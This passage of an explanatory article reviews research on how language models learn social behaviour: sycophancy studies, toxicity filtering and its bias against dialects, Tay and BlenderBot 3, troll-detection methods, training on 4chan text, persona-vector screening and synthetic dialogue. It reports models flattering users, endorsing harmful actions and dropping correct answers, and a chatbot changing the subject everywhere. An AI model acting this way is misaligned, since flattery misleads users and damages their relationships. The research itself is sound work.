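| Habit | People | Models |
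|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 22% | 76% |
| Hedges instead of advising directly | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not ways to change the situation | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the assumptions behind the question | 60% | 90% |

The team also used a Reddit forum called AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers decide who was at fault. One person had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. Readers blamed the litterer, because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

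A model can avoid flattery and still judge people badly. When the models could answer only with a verdict, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the people readers had blamed and blamed 5% of those they had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored as the least sycophantic, clearing only 18% of the people readers had blamed, but it also blamed 47% of those they had cleared.

A larger study followed in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of quarrels where Reddit readers had blamed the poster, and endorsed 47% of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

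The rates for general advice and for harmful behaviour leave out answers that took no clear position. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. The team did this because its software could reliably recognise open approval and disapproval but not anything in between. Other ways of counting gave the same overall pattern.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

The *Science* study also tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and the other half got one that didn't.

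People who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a scale from 1 to 7. Their willingness to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour was 0.49 points lower, or about 10%. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

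Nevertheless, people rated the flattering replies higher for quality and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Developers who train on such ratings reward replies that leave users' relationships worse off. One likely reason for the harm is that the flattering replies less often mentioned the other person or addressed their side of the quarrel.

An important weakness of the experiment is that it compared flattery with criticism, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they instructed the unflattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had considered using neutral replies instead, but readers often took them as approval.

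Greater willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement either. The team deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants may have been right. A woman who didn't invite an abusive cousin to her wedding doesn't owe him an apology, and a chatbot that talks her into one has given her bad advice. The study also measured people's intentions, and nobody checked whether they later reconciled.

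Another difficulty is that the human baseline comes from Redditors, who answer strangers they will never meet and hear only one side of the story. A close friend might be gentler, and might flatter almost as often as a chatbot does. The Reddit answers also reflect mainly American norms. Cheng's team got similar results when it had paid workers judge instead, but those workers were strangers too. The studies are evidence that models flatter more than advisers on a public forum do, but they can't show that models flatter more than people's friends do.

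Forum readers have the advantage of not being the person they judge. Readers of AmITheAsshole upvote comments that tell the poster he was wrong, while participants who imagined themselves in the poster's place gave higher ratings to the reply that took their side. Upvotes and thumbs-ups both record approval, but a model can learn opposite lessons from them about the same quarrel.

People may also fail to notice flattery. For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one of which tended to agree with their mistaken ideas. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one. But 71% noticed no difference between the two, and on average they rated both as equally helpful and reliable. A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that corrected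 the students.

### Copied from polite people or produced by rewards

Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy, and the preference data do contain some bias toward it. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets and found that the preferred replies were more comforting and indirect than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the assumptions behind a question.

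Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked whether sycophancy actually appears at that stage. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. Averaged over the three, the scores were:

| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
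| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Comforts, hedges or accepts assumptions when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase in flattering advice came earlier, when developers fine-tuned the models on example replies. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came later, from a stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems rather than people's approval.

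Some of the agreement appears to come from pretraining. Base models already scored 72% on the opinion test, where 50% would mean agreeing and disagreeing equally often. Each question in the test follows a person's description of their beliefs, so the agreement may come from a base model continuing in that person's voice rather than from politeness. Base models also gave more garbled answers, which makes their scores less certain.

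Accepting a question's assumptions looks more like a fault that models copied from people. The base models already did it often, and the human advisers did it in 60% of their answers. When somebody asks how to get a cousin to stop being so lazy, most people offer tips without asking whether the cousin is lazy, just as most would tell a white lie about a bad poem.

Comforting and hedging, however, each appeared in only about a fifth of people's answers, and both became much more common in all three models during fine-tuning. The example replies used in fine-tuning are therefore a more likely source of these habits than ordinary conversation. Other language models had written many of those replies after their own preference training, so what earlier raters approved of may have indirectly shaped the new models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't trace this influence.

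They did identify a direction in each model's internal activity that made its answers more or less sycophantic, and measured how strongly different training texts activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model were all sets of example replies. A collection of Reddit answers ranked by upvotes scored lower than both the example replies and the preference data. This fits the idea that onlookers' approval encourages less flattery, but the measure may partly reflect tone, since the highest-scoring datasets were full of words such as "glad" and "pleased".

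On this evidence, models learn some readiness to agree from human text, and developers add most of the comforting and hedging later. Rewarding models for approval probably contributes directly, as with GPT-4o, and indirectly, when a newer model learns from examples written by a model trained this way. Much of this behavior would therefore remain even if developers removed hostile or overly polite conversation from the pretraining data.

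The results may not hold for larger systems. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their final versions still scored between 74% and 87% on the advice test in November 2026. The *Science* study also covered larger systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but all its models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither set of scores covers the leading assistants of late 2026, so these studies can't show how much OpenAI and its competitors have reduced flattery since the GPT-4o episode gave them good reason to.

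### Kindness and accuracy

A good friend can be kind about a plan and still point out its problems. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that training a model to be kind can make it less accurate. They had a language model rewrite example replies in the style of a trusted friend, with more empathy and reassurance, and instructed it to preserve "all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content".

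The team then fine-tuned five models on the warmer replies. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering factual and medical questions. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. Fine-tuning the models to be cold didn't cause a similar rise in errors, which suggests that the warmth was responsible, not the extra training.

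Since the instructions said to preserve the facts, the models probably didn't learn their errors from false statements in the examples. Persona selection could explain the errors, since people who console a grieving friend tend not to correct her if she gets a date wrong. The instructions also asked for replies that validated users' feelings, and a model that learns to say "I understand why you feel that way" could easily start saying "you're right".

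The *Science* study suggests that warmth by itself does little harm to readers. One experiment presented flattering and critical replies in either a friendly or a machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

Asking a model to be blunt isn't a good solution. Cheng's team added a request for "direct advice, even if critical" to the AmITheAsshole posts. GPT-4o cleared 41% of the people whom readers had blamed, down from 52%, but the share of people it wrongly blamed rose from 5% to 10%. Llama 4 Scout cleared only 8% of the people whom readers had blamed, down from 34%, but it also blamed 77% of those whom readers hadn't blamed. The request mostly made Llama harsher without improving its judgment of who was at fault.

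The preference loss rewards whatever distinguishes the two replies in a pair. If the honest reply is usually curt and the flattering one friendly, raters who choose friendliness will also train the model to flatter. A more promising approach is for developers to write both replies in the same warm tone. Both could sympathise with the man's wish to leave his job, but only one would explain the problem with the rent. Raters would also need to check the figures, or they may just choose the reply with the more pleasant news.

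## Filtering and labelling conversational data

Raters can only choose among replies that a model can already write. Developers can intervene earlier by changing the conversations the model learns from. The simplest way is to delete the bad ones, but a program has to identify them, which is difficult.

### Word lists

The simplest filter deletes any comment or web page that contains a word from a banned list. Google's researchers used this method in 2019 to clean C4, a widely used collection of web text, removing every page that contained a word from a public list of several hundred obscene terms.

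A word list misses contempt expressed without banned words, such as "People like you shouldn't have children." This is probably why, in the study by Roller and colleagues, a classifier flagged many more of the Reddit-trained chatbot's replies than a word list did.

Filtering with a word list deletes a lot of harmless text, and it affects some groups far more than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues used a program to estimate the dialect of pages in C4. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Some of these pages were presumably abusive or pornographic. But people also swear when they are delighted for a friend, and a word list removes those pages too.

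The filter also deletes apologies that repeat an insult, such as "I'm sorry I called you a bastard".

### Toxicity classifiers

Developers can instead delete everything that a toxicity classifier scores above a chosen cut-off. A good classifier can recognise an insult that contains no swearwords, because it has learned from examples that people labelled.

Even an accurate classifier deletes a lot of civil text, because most text is civil. Suppose a forum has a million comments, of which 5% are hostile, and the classifier catches 80% of the hostile comments and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It deletes 40,000 hostile comments and 28,500 civil ones, so about 42% of the deleted comments are civil. The hostile share of the remaining comments falls from 5% to about 1.1%. Many developers would accept this result if the 28,500 civil comments were a random selection.

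*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured the perplexity of models that researchers had modified to write less toxic text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Detoxification raised perplexity much more on African American English, and on text with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", than on White-aligned English.

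Toxicity datasets contain misleading correlations. If many of the examples that mention gay people are abusive, a program can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Models detoxified using these datasets avoided such words and certain dialects in their own writing. They also got worse at continuing text in African American English.

This matters for social skill because a system has to understand people before it can be polite to them. In African American English, "He been told you that", with stress on "been", means he told you long ago. A model trained on few examples of this usage may miss the speaker's irritation and reply cheerfully. These were older models, but the dialect is still scarce in major datasets, and *Dialect vs Demographics* attributes this partly to filters.

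Filtering can also make a model less capable in general. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 1.5-billion-parameter models, varying the age of the text, its sources and the filters. Filtering out toxic text reduced the risk of toxic output but lowered scores on standard tests. Li and colleagues, summarising these results in a later study, say the filtered models were worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

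Longpre and colleagues also found that they couldn't predict a filter's effects from the characteristics of the text. A developer who wants to know how a filter affects a model therefore has to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and few developers can afford to do this with full-size models.

Classifiers also often judge each comment separately, which is a particular problem for conversation. Suppose a gardener writes that only a moron would plant tomatoes in March. Another person replies that he has a greenhouse and that calling him a moron doesn't help. The gardener answers, "Fair enough, sorry about the moron thing." A classifier may delete all three comments because each contains an insult. If it deletes only the first, the training data keeps the apology without the comment that prompted it. Either way, the data loses an example of repair, which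 was already scarce in recorded conversation.

### From Tay to BlenderBot 3

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, users had it posting racist remarks and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts were sentences that users had asked Tay to repeat. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

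If some users caused the damage, the obvious remedy is to stop learning from them. Meta collected data to test this with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that it put on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of these conversations. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of the conversations met that definition. They estimated that about 30% of participants tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages.

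A single flagged message is enough to meet the 5% rule in a conversation of fewer than 20 messages, so the 30% probably includes some people who swore once.

Paid raters then judged about 13,000 individual messages, some written by people and some by the chatbot, with three raters for each:

| | People | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, all conversations | 66.3% | 83.1% |
| Good, standard conversations | 75.4% | 85.5% |
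| Good, adversarial conversations | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Inappropriate, all conversations | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Inappropriate, standard conversations | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Inappropriate, adversarial conversations | 23.0% | 2.4% |

A second program replaced any BlenderBot reply it classified as unsafe with a stock sentence, but nobody screened the users' messages. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the chatbot had better manners than Americans. The users also had no reason to be good conversation partners. Raters marked down 10.7% of their messages for ignoring the chatbot's last remark, which would be rude to a friend but is normal when trying out a chatbot.

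As training data, though, the messages were as poor as the ratings suggest. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot on different parts of the data and used a reward model to score its replies. The original version scored 83.3%. Adding all the users' messages to the training data lowered the score to 79.0%, while adding all the chatbot's own messages raised it slightly, to 84.2%.

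### SafetyMix and the problem of trolls

A developer has to identify the bad users before ignoring them. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test for this called SafetyMix. Simulated users supply messages labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a program has to learn from them to recognise unsafe messages. Half the users are helpers, who label everything correctly. The other half are trolls, and the standard troll mislabels messages 80% of the time.

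The test measures how often the resulting safety classifier is wrong, not how a chatbot behaves. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

The best method on the standard trolls removes both users and single messages:

1. Divide the data into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the others and have it predict the labels of the messages left out.
2. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions. If the share is above a threshold, delete everything from that user.
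3. Among the remaining users, delete the individual messages where the label and the prediction disagree.
4. Train the final classifier on what is left.

This can work even though the classifiers in the first step learn partly from trolls. When half the users get 80% of their labels wrong, 40% of all labels are wrong, so most are still correct. Looking at all of a user's labels together helps because a helper may disagree with the prediction once or twice, while a troll does so repeatedly.

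The last column of this table concerns "gaslight trolls", who send only cleverly disguised abuse and always label it safe:

| Method | Error with standard trolls | Error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all trolls, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

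When the data came only from helpers, the error rate was 4%. Adding standard trolls raised it to 31%, and removing suspicious users and messages reduced it to 12%. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable because even perfect removal leaves less data to learn from.

The method that achieved the 12% threw away nearly as much good data as bad, since only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolling. Deleting whole users, when used alone, also discarded good data, because the standard troll labels a fifth of his messages correctly.

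None of the methods helped against gaslight trolls, and most made things worse. This result is the more important one for learning from conversation, because transcripts are unlabelled and a model trained to imitate them learns from every message as an example to follow. Ju and colleagues point out that their real chat data were in the same position, as if the users had marked all their own messages safe.

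They found that judging users as a whole worked better on real data too. They had raters label 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot conversations, then compared a method that scored each message alone with one that also considered the user's other messages. The second method identified bad messages more accurately. It could do so because it relied on a safety classifier already trained on other labelled data, rather than on the users' own labels.

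SafetyMix is a small, artificial test. Each training set had only about 200 messages from roughly 20 users, and its trolls fall into neater types than real ones do. Ju and colleagues also expect trolls to behave differently from place to place, and mention the contrast between Tay and Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot in China.

### BlenderBot 3x

Meta filtered out unreliable users' data when it built BlenderBot's successor, BlenderBot 3x, but the gain was modest. A reward model trained on all the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings agreed with paid raters 80.7% of the time. Dropping the unreliable users' ratings raised this to 82.0%. Training on paid raters' judgments instead raised it to 88.8%, with only a quarter as much data.

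The gain is small partly because people who abuse a chatbot often rate its replies honestly. For example, a user trying to make a chatbot swear may still give a thumbs-down to a nonsensical reply. In adversarial conversations, raters agreed that 81% of the replies with a thumbs-up were good, compared with 92% in standard conversations.

Judging individual replies led to a greater improvement. The team used its best reward model to label every chatbot reply in the data as good or bad, then trained the smaller BlenderBot to write more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. Its score rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, and to 94.5% after a second round. These scores somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results. But human raters also preferred the finished BlenderBot 3x, calling 94.4% of its replies good, compared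 with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

BlenderBot 3x therefore learned mainly from selected chatbot replies. The people chatting with the bot supplied the topics and some of the ratings, but the project made little use of their own social behaviour.

### Why people insult chatbots

More recent data suggest that many insults come from disappointed customers rather than trolls. The company Searchable analysed messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the sample at 8 million messages. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* reports the company's main findings that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

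葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese article *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure by the chatbot, such as ignoring instructions, giving a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstanding the request. Another 8% came after the chatbot refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user.

Removing every user who had ever insulted a chatbot would exclude a third of users, including many with a legitimate complaint. A message such as "No, you idiot, I said March" contains a correction the model should learn from, even though it shouldn't imitate the insult. Removal by user works best with a threshold, as in Meta's method, so that a single outburst has little effect on whether a user is removed.

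Searchable also found that chatbots solved the user's problem 24% of the time when the user was insulting and 35% of the time otherwise. People are more likely to swear when a problem is hard or the chatbot has already failed several times, and those problems are less likely to get solved anyway. The difference therefore doesn't show that rudeness makes chatbots less helpful.

Anthropic has tried to reduce the worst abuse by forbidding "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models in its rules since 12 November 2026. The wording suggests that the ban doesn't cover a person who loses patience over a spreadsheet formula, so insults like most of those in Searchable's data will presumably continue.

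### Labels instead of deletion

Deleting a hostile comment from the training data prevents a model from learning to imitate it, but also from using it to learn to recognise hostility. An alternative is to keep the comment and label it as hostile.

In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two ways to label training text for toxicity. The first puts a score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", in front of each piece of text. The second uses a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post." The model learns to predict text that follows each kind of label. When developers later want a civil reply, they begin the prompt with "toxicity: 0" or "This is a non-toxic post."

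The earlier example of the failed driving test, where a model that imitates people taunts the woman 70% of the time, shows why this can work. Suppose somebody has labelled the taunts unkind and the other replies kind. The model then learns two distributions, and when a developer asks for a kind reply, it gives sympathy nearly every time:

$$p(\text{reply}) = 0.7\; p(\text{reply} \mid \text{unkind}) + 0.3\; p(\text{reply} \mid \text{kind})$$

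The method depends on accurate labels. The taunt "Skill issue" contains no rude word, so an automatic classifier might well score it as civil. The model would then taunt her as often as before, even when a developer asked it to be kind. If the classifier marks a dialect as toxic, a model asked for non-toxic text would also avoid that dialect.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested both kinds of label on a small model. They used Perspective API to score its replies to two sets of prompts, with 100 as the most toxic. On ToxiGen, which includes hostile statements about minorities, an ordinary model scored 41.4. The numerical labels lowered this to 22.0 and the sentence labels to 19.0. The labels hardly helped on RealToxicityPrompts, the half-sentences Gehman and colleagues collected from web pages. The numerical labels lowered the score from 31.2 to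 28.3, and the sentence labels lowered it to 30.1.

Meta tried a related idea with BlenderBot 3x. The team kept the hostile conversations but replaced the chatbot's unsafe replies with a stock answer for the model to learn from: "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" In the most hostile test conversations, the share of safe replies rose from about 60% to over 99%.

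But the small model started giving the stock answer everywhere, and the reward model's score for its conversation fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The team then varied the wording and trained the model not to use stock answers in harmless conversations, which brought the score back to 90.4% without making the replies less safe.

This approach avoids the main drawback of deletion, because the model still learns to recognise hostility and respond to it. But BlenderBot learned to respond by changing the subject. Changing the subject is a reasonable response to a troll but a poor one to a woman who has just described an assault, and a classifier that looks for sensitive words could easily confuse the two.

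### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li and colleagues went further and deliberately added toxic text. They argue that a model must be trained on enough of it to form a clear internal concept of toxicity, which later training can suppress.

The argument starts from the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, such as the one for rudeness. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, so some directions must lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

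$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, with length 1. If two directions are at right angles, their overlap is 0, and a developer can change one concept without affecting the other. If the directions for rudeness and slang are 30 degrees apart, their overlap is about 0.87, and pushing the model away from rudeness also pushes it away from most slang.

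A toy experiment gave some support to the idea that rare concepts become more entangled. The team trained a tiny model with four internal dimensions on artificial sequences that gave it twelve features to store. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were much more entangled than the others. As the team added more examples of them, their entanglement fell to about 0.8, roughly the same level as the rest.

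They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. All versions learned from the same clean text, taken from C4. The team added posts from 4chan, the forum GPT-4chan was trained on, until they made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total, so versions with more 4chan posts didn't have less clean text. The team trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

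The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan in their training data rose to 20%. But they also got steadily better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan slightly improved their results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

To look for a clearer internal concept of toxicity, the team used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. They trained one for each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. However, the 4chan model had more heads where the probe was very accurate, and those heads matter for the next step.

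That step was steering. While the model is writing, a program shifts the activity of the 30 best heads away from toxicity. These are the results for the clean model and for the one with 10% 4chan, with the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of damage to the model:

| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
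| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was far less toxic than the clean model on both tests. Above 10% 4chan data, the benefit shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

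A fairer comparison is between models that steering has damaged about equally, such as the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88) and the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85). The 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. The best scores, 2.6 and 7.1, came with a loss of 3.23. That is a perplexity of about 25, nearly double the original 13 or so, which few developers would accept.

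Most developers rely on further training instead of steering, and here the results depended on the method. After fine-tuning on example replies, the 4chan model scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, only slightly better than the clean model's 39.3. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies, the 4chan model did much better than the clean model, scoring 27.5 against 38.9 on ToxiGen and 13.0 against 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, with hardly any difference in loss. This is the strongest evidence in the study that some exposure to hostility can help an assistant.

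The team also attacked the models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. That difference of 15 prompts could easily be due to chance.

### How far the 4chan result goes

The models were tiny by current standards and learned from 20 to 26 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the K2-Horizon developers used. The argument about crowded directions also gives a reason to expect a different result at a larger scale. A bigger model has more room to keep its concepts apart, and trillions of tokens of web text include many hostile examples even if their share is very small, so the model may form a clear concept of toxicity without anyone adding 4chan. Li and colleagues say that developers should determine the right share of 4chan data by experiment, and describe 25% as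 exaggerated and not recommended.

Their clean model was also trained on unusually clean data, because C4 had already been filtered with the word list. The results are therefore better evidence against removing all hostile text than for adding more of it to a normal web collection.

A model with a low toxicity score may also still have bad manners. Perspective API doesn't measure whether a reply is considerate, and the tests didn't include conversations with a grieving or angry user. The study also doesn't establish whether training on 4chan makes a model more prone to emergent misalignment. It might, because two billion tokens of 4chan posts give the model a vivid, unpleasant character that later training could bring out. Testing this would require fine-tuning both models on the same flawed data and comparing how easily each becomes misaligned.

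### Screening by a model's internal activity

All the filters described so far look for something visible in the text, so they are almost useless against flattery. For example, a toxicity classifier would give a perfect score to a reply that praises a hopeless plan for a café, because the reply contains no insults.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) proposes judging a training example by its effect on the model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction like the one described earlier for rudeness. The researchers mainly studied three traits, which they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Given only a trait's name and description, their software writes the test questions and the instructions for showing or avoiding the trait.

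To screen a dataset, the researchers give the model each user's message $x_i$ and compare two replies. One is the reply in the dataset, $y_i$, and the other is what the model would have written anyway, $y_i'$. The score for $n$ examples is the average difference along the persona vector:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\big] \cdot \hat{v}$$

Here $a$ is the model's average activity over a reply and $\hat{v}$ is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. The score subtracts the value for the model's own reply because some messages invite a trait. For example, almost any reply to a request for a love poem will sound flattering. The score rises only if the reply in the dataset flatters more than the model already would, and so could teach it something new.

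The researchers tried this on the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each trait, they selected high-scoring, low-scoring and random examples, then fine-tuned models on each set. Models trained on the high-scoring examples showed more of the trait than those trained on the random ones, and models trained on the low-scoring examples usually showed less.

The pattern mostly held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly displayed the trait. Measuring internal activity therefore revealed something that a careful reader of the examples would miss. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector. Replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination, presumably because the chatbot had guessed what the user meant instead of asking.

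That last case is also a matter of manners, since a considerate person asks for clarification rather than risk giving a long answer to the wrong question. Few people would have thought to delete such replies from a dataset, because they aren't offensive or obviously false.

The method requires the model to write a new reply to every message in the dataset, which takes a lot of compute for millions of conversations. It also detects only the traits that a developer has named. For example, a screen for evil, sycophancy and hallucination might miss a dataset that would make a model condescending. And because the scores come from one model's internal activity, they may not predict how the data would affect a different model.

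The evidence so far comes from fine-tuning on chatbot replies. Screening raw human conversation with persona vectors would be harder, because forum comments differ from an assistant's replies in many harmless ways, such as length and spelling, and some of these differences could affect the score. The vectors are more useful when companies turn chat logs into training examples, which is also when a flattering or careless reply would do the most direct damage.

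### What developers disclose

Meta published an unusually full account of BlenderBot 3x, including the 5% rule, the raters' judgments and the results of methods that failed. It also released the conversations of participating users, after removing identifying details.

Companies describe the filters behind their main products much more briefly. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data, and filters that reduce personal information. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions removing duplicates and classifying text. Neither gives the share of conversation that the filters removed, so outsiders can't check whether the filtering also removed a dialect or a kind of argument.

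The K2-Horizon developers disclosed more in 2026 about how they chose their data. They chose it by expected benchmark scores, which could reveal the loss of general ability that Longpre and colleagues measured. This method is much less likely to reveal that apologies are missing, because a model can do well in mathematics and coding without training on examples of people making up after a quarrel.

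## Conversation written, staged or generated for training

If recorded conversation contains too few apologies, developers can get more without asking couples for their private messages. They can pay people to talk under guidelines, have a language model write the dialogue, or have models talk to each other and keep the conversations that went well. They can also write a description of the character they want and train the model to match it.

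### Paying people to talk

Paid collections are small because they are expensive to produce. *SODA* (Kim, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) uses for comparison several sets of human-written dialogue, each with between 7,000 and 25,000 dialogues and an average length of 4 to 15 turns. Four turns are enough for someone to share bad news and get some sympathy, but hardly enough for a misunderstanding, a quarrel and a reconciliation.

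The guidelines also shape what people say. For PersonaChat, workers played characters described in a few sentences. Its dialogues had the least varied vocabulary of all the sets, presumably because the workers kept returning to those descriptions.

### A million dialogues from social facts

Kim and colleagues wanted far more everyday talk than they could pay people for, so they had GPT-3.5 write it. When they simply asked for a long conversation between two people, the results were dull. They therefore began each dialogue with a different fact from a large database of everyday events and people's reactions to them:

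1. They picked a fact, such as that people have to take a first step to get closer to a goal.
2. A template turned it into two plain sentences about someone called Madeleine.
3. GPT-3.5 expanded these into a short story in which a coach encourages her.
4. GPT-3.5 then wrote the conversation. Madeleine worries that she isn't training hard enough, and the coach tells her that they will figure it out together.

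This produced 2.2 million dialogues at about two cents each, or roughly $44,000 in total. Filters removed nearly a third of them and left 1,486,896.

The filters removed some of the hardest social situations by discarding dialogues about crimes and emergencies (4.3%) and those with more than two speakers (11.3%). But "apology" was among the most common topics in the stories about what people want to do after an event. A model can write both the quarrel and the apology, while the record of the flatmates who made up over a pizza contains only their angry messages.

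### What "more natural" means to a reader

Raters compared 300 SODA dialogues, which GPT-3.5 generated, with 300 from each of two older collections. They preferred SODA on almost every criterion, including how naturally the conversation flowed. But the older collections were also staged. DailyDialog contains everyday dialogues from material for learners of English, and BlendedSkillTalk contains conversations between paid workers. The comparison shows that GPT-3.5 could stage a conversation better than these people did, but not how SODA compares with two friends talking.

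The raters also read the conversations rather than taking part in them. A reader can easily tell whether one remark follows smoothly from the last. Real talk is full of false starts and references that only two people understand, so it can seem less natural on the page than a script does. Readers in the study by Mayor's team often mistook real phone calls for ones generated by a model. A participant would notice other things, such as whether the listener remembered what she had said, or offered comfort before she had finished explaining. Text also leaves out the timing of speech.

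Raters found dialogues based on the social facts more specific and more interesting than ones GPT-3.5 wrote without them, but the difference in natural flow was small enough to be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues then trained a model called COSMO on the dialogues. Raters preferred its replies to the original human-written ones in DailyDialog 55% of the time. When raters compared a larger COSMO with the December 2022 version of ChatGPT, they found COSMO's replies more natural 61% of the time and ChatGPT's more specific 70% of the time, with no overall preference. The team suspects that training ChatGPT to be informative made it worse at small talk.

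### One round of practice

A model that learns from SODA is still only imitating. In Sotopia-π, Wang and colleagues let models try things out in conversation and learn from what worked. One round goes like this:

1. GPT-4 invents 100 social tasks, each with a scenario and a private goal for each of two characters. In one example of such a task, Sam wants Mia to join a trip that she has already turned down.
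2. Models play each task with ten different pairs of characters, which gives 1,000 conversations. A character can speak, gesture, do something or leave.
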